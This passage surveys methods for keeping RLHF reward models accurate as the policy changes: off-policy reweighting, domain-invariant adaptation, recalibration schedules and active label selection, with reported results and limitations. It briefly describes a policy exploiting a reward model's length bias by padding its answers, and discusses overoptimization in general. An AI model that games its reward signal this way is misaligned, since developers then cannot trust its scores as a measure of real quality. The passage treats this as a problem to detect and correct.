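New labels cost time and money, so some researchers try to update the reward model with the labels they already have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that a reward model can't fit every answer perfectly. Ordinary training makes it most accurate on the answers that the original policy gave most often, and more data from that policy does not change this. Their method counts a comparison of answers a and b more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write them:

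weight = (p_now(a) × p_now(b)) / (p_old(a) × p_old(b)),

where p_now and p_old are the answers' probabilities under the current and original policies. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. The label remains valid because people's preference between two given texts does not depend on which policy wrote them.

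The researchers retrained the reward model with these weights and reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the final policy's answers to reference answers.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
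| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

These gains on summaries are large, and they require no new labels and about a fifth more computing time. They level off with repeated retraining, as the gains did in the loop with new labels. In a longer run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 71.7% after two retrainings, 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four.

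However, much of the improvement comes from moving the KL reference rather than from the weights. In a separate test with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so the reweighted reward model added roughly 1 to 4 points. For comparison, results for this policy varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds in the main experiment.

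Reweighting is limited by how much the old and new answers overlap, even though the weights always exist in principle because a language model gives every answer some probability. At a KL distance of D, a typical answer from the current policy is roughly e^D times as likely as it was under the original policy, and a pair of such answers is e^(2D) times as likely. By this rough measure, the dataset's 278,496 pairs would include only about one typical pair at a KL distance of about 6, but the loop with new labels made its largest difference at distances of 50 and more.

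Long before that point, a few comparisons with very large weights dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes 100 times as many comparisons.

To control the weights, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A weight of one million becomes about 1.01, so hardly any comparison counts for much more than before. A weight of e^(−200), which is possible for a long answer that the policy has stopped giving, becomes 0.82, so in practice the method mainly discounts comparisons of answers that the policy no longer gives. This keeps training stable, but the correction is much weaker than the one the proof describes. The method also requires the original policy's probability for every answer, which developers may not have for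 data from other sources.

### Adapting to unlabeled answers

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use new answers from the current policy but no new labels. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to distinguish the model's internal features for the old, labeled answers from its features for the new ones. The rest of the network learns to make the two sets of features indistinguishable while still predicting the old labels. If this works, the features that separate good from bad among the old answers also separate them among the new ones.

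DIAL helped with several fixed shifts. When the researchers transferred English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. They also tried DIAL during policy training, on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process. After each pass of PPO, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Across three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a frozen reward model.

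The test is small and has only two kinds of correct behavior, and there are reasons to doubt that its results carry over to overoptimization. Wu and Choudhury warn that the network may match the two sets of answers through a shortcut. In their example, the old task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the new one is to find the fruit among vegetables. The network could treat fruits and vegetables as interchangeable and still follow the useless rule "not a fruit."

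Matching can also hide a fall in quality. In comparison data, people rejected half of the answers. If 90% of an overoptimized policy's new answers deserve rejection, a network that makes the new answers look like the old ones will give many of these bad answers the features of preferred answers. Only new judgments could show that the proportion of bad answers had risen. The method also trains two parts of the network against each other, which can be unstable.

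### When to recalibrate

The simplest arrangement is to retrain on a fixed schedule. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in production, describes retraining the reward model whenever a new batch of preference data arrives. Each retrained version did better on the new batch and the same or slightly better on older ones. The new data therefore did not erase what the reward model had already learned, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding in favor of pooling. Because performance on older batches changed so little, testing on them would have shown little reason to retrain.

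Other developers recalibrate only when they see a warning sign. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a reward model that favored long answers. The developers first tried to remove this bias before training by varying the lengths in the data, adding adversarial examples and changing the architecture. Tests on fixed data often failed to predict whether the policy would exploit length, as one would expect from Lamparth and colleagues' proof. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model as soon as the policy began to pad its answers.

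A trigger of this kind reacts quickly, but only to a symptom that someone has chosen to monitor, and some symptoms, such as subtly wrong explanations, are harder to measure than length. Recalibrating on a schedule can catch problems that nobody anticipated, if people label the current policy's outputs. The two approaches work well together, and a small sample of human comparisons can also trigger recalibration if people's choices differ clearly from the reward model's predictions.

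Ackermann and colleagues got worse final results when they retrained the reward model more often than every 100,000 samples. They suspect this happened because they reset PPO's value network, which estimates expected scores, at each retraining, and the network then needed a while to become accurate again.

Small continuous updates avoid such resets. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four arrangements for a 9-billion-parameter policy:

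- **Offline:** collect all comparisons from the original policy, then train once.
- **Periodic:** collect 25,600 comparisons from the latest policy, retrain both models from their starting points on everything so far, and repeat.
- **Continuous:** update both models after every 64 comparisons.
- **Directed:** update continuously, but use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare.

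The other three arrangements did much better than offline training, and directed updating did best. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training on 200,000. The researchers project that with one million comparisons it would match offline training on one billion, but this extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the amount of data they tested.

With continuous updating, the policy's win rate rose and then collapsed, even though new labels kept arriving. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Repeated recalibration can evidently fail because of the training algorithm as well as the reward model.

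The judge was again a simulation, this time a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random according to its implied probability, so it was inconsistent in the way Bradley–Terry assumes. Its choices were not affected by fatigue or by new ways of misleading a judge. The same model also supplied the final win rates.

### Which answers to label

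Spending labels where the reward model was least certain did not help in an early test. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble with 417 million parameters per member on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one and revealed its label, until they had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random, nor was choosing the one with a predicted preference closest to 50% or the one that a randomly picked member scored highest.

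Predictions near 50% are a poor guide to which pairs to label because people may be divided on a pair, in which case another label adds little information. Disagreement among ensemble members is supposed to identify the pairs on which the reward model lacks information. To check this, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* later found the same weakness in reward model ensembles. Gleave and Irving also caution that testing on a fixed pool of existing pairs may understate the benefit of selecting pairs by disagreement, since newly written pairs could be more informative.

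The DeepMind experiment supports that caution. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 new answers, giving 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 small additional output networks, and the researchers sent the judge the pair on which these networks disagreed most about the likely preference. When the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, that pair was "positive" against "neutral." The networks disagreed least about "Positive" against "Positive sentiment," and a judgment on that pair would have added almost no information. Policies were worse when the pair was picked at random from the same 16 answers, so selecting by disagreement probably helped, though the version that did so also had a slightly more complex reward model.

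Oh and colleagues found the opposite in the same year. They selected the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses whose rewards, as implied by the policy's own probabilities, differed most. For policies with up to 7 billion parameters, this had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped mainly where training was unstable. With Gemma-2B and a safety-focused judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it unchanged.

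The two results are compatible, because a wide gap in implied reward marks a pair where the policy strongly favors one answer, whereas the DeepMind rule selected pairs for disagreement. Together with the 2022 result, they suggest that selection is worthwhile when developers can choose among many new answers and have a good estimate of uncertainty. Otherwise, random choice is a strong alternative and takes almost no extra work.

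Developers can seek out uncertain answers for labeling and still penalize them in training. A label can show whether an unfamiliar answer is good, and the penalty keeps the policy from relying on that answer until then. But labeling the answers on which an ensemble disagrees will rarely expose an error that all its models share.

Developers can guard against this by reserving some labels for randomly chosen pairs of the policy's answers. If half of those answers are lists, 200 reserved labels will include about 100 comparisons of a list with a paragraph, which is enough to reveal a shared one-point bias toward lists.
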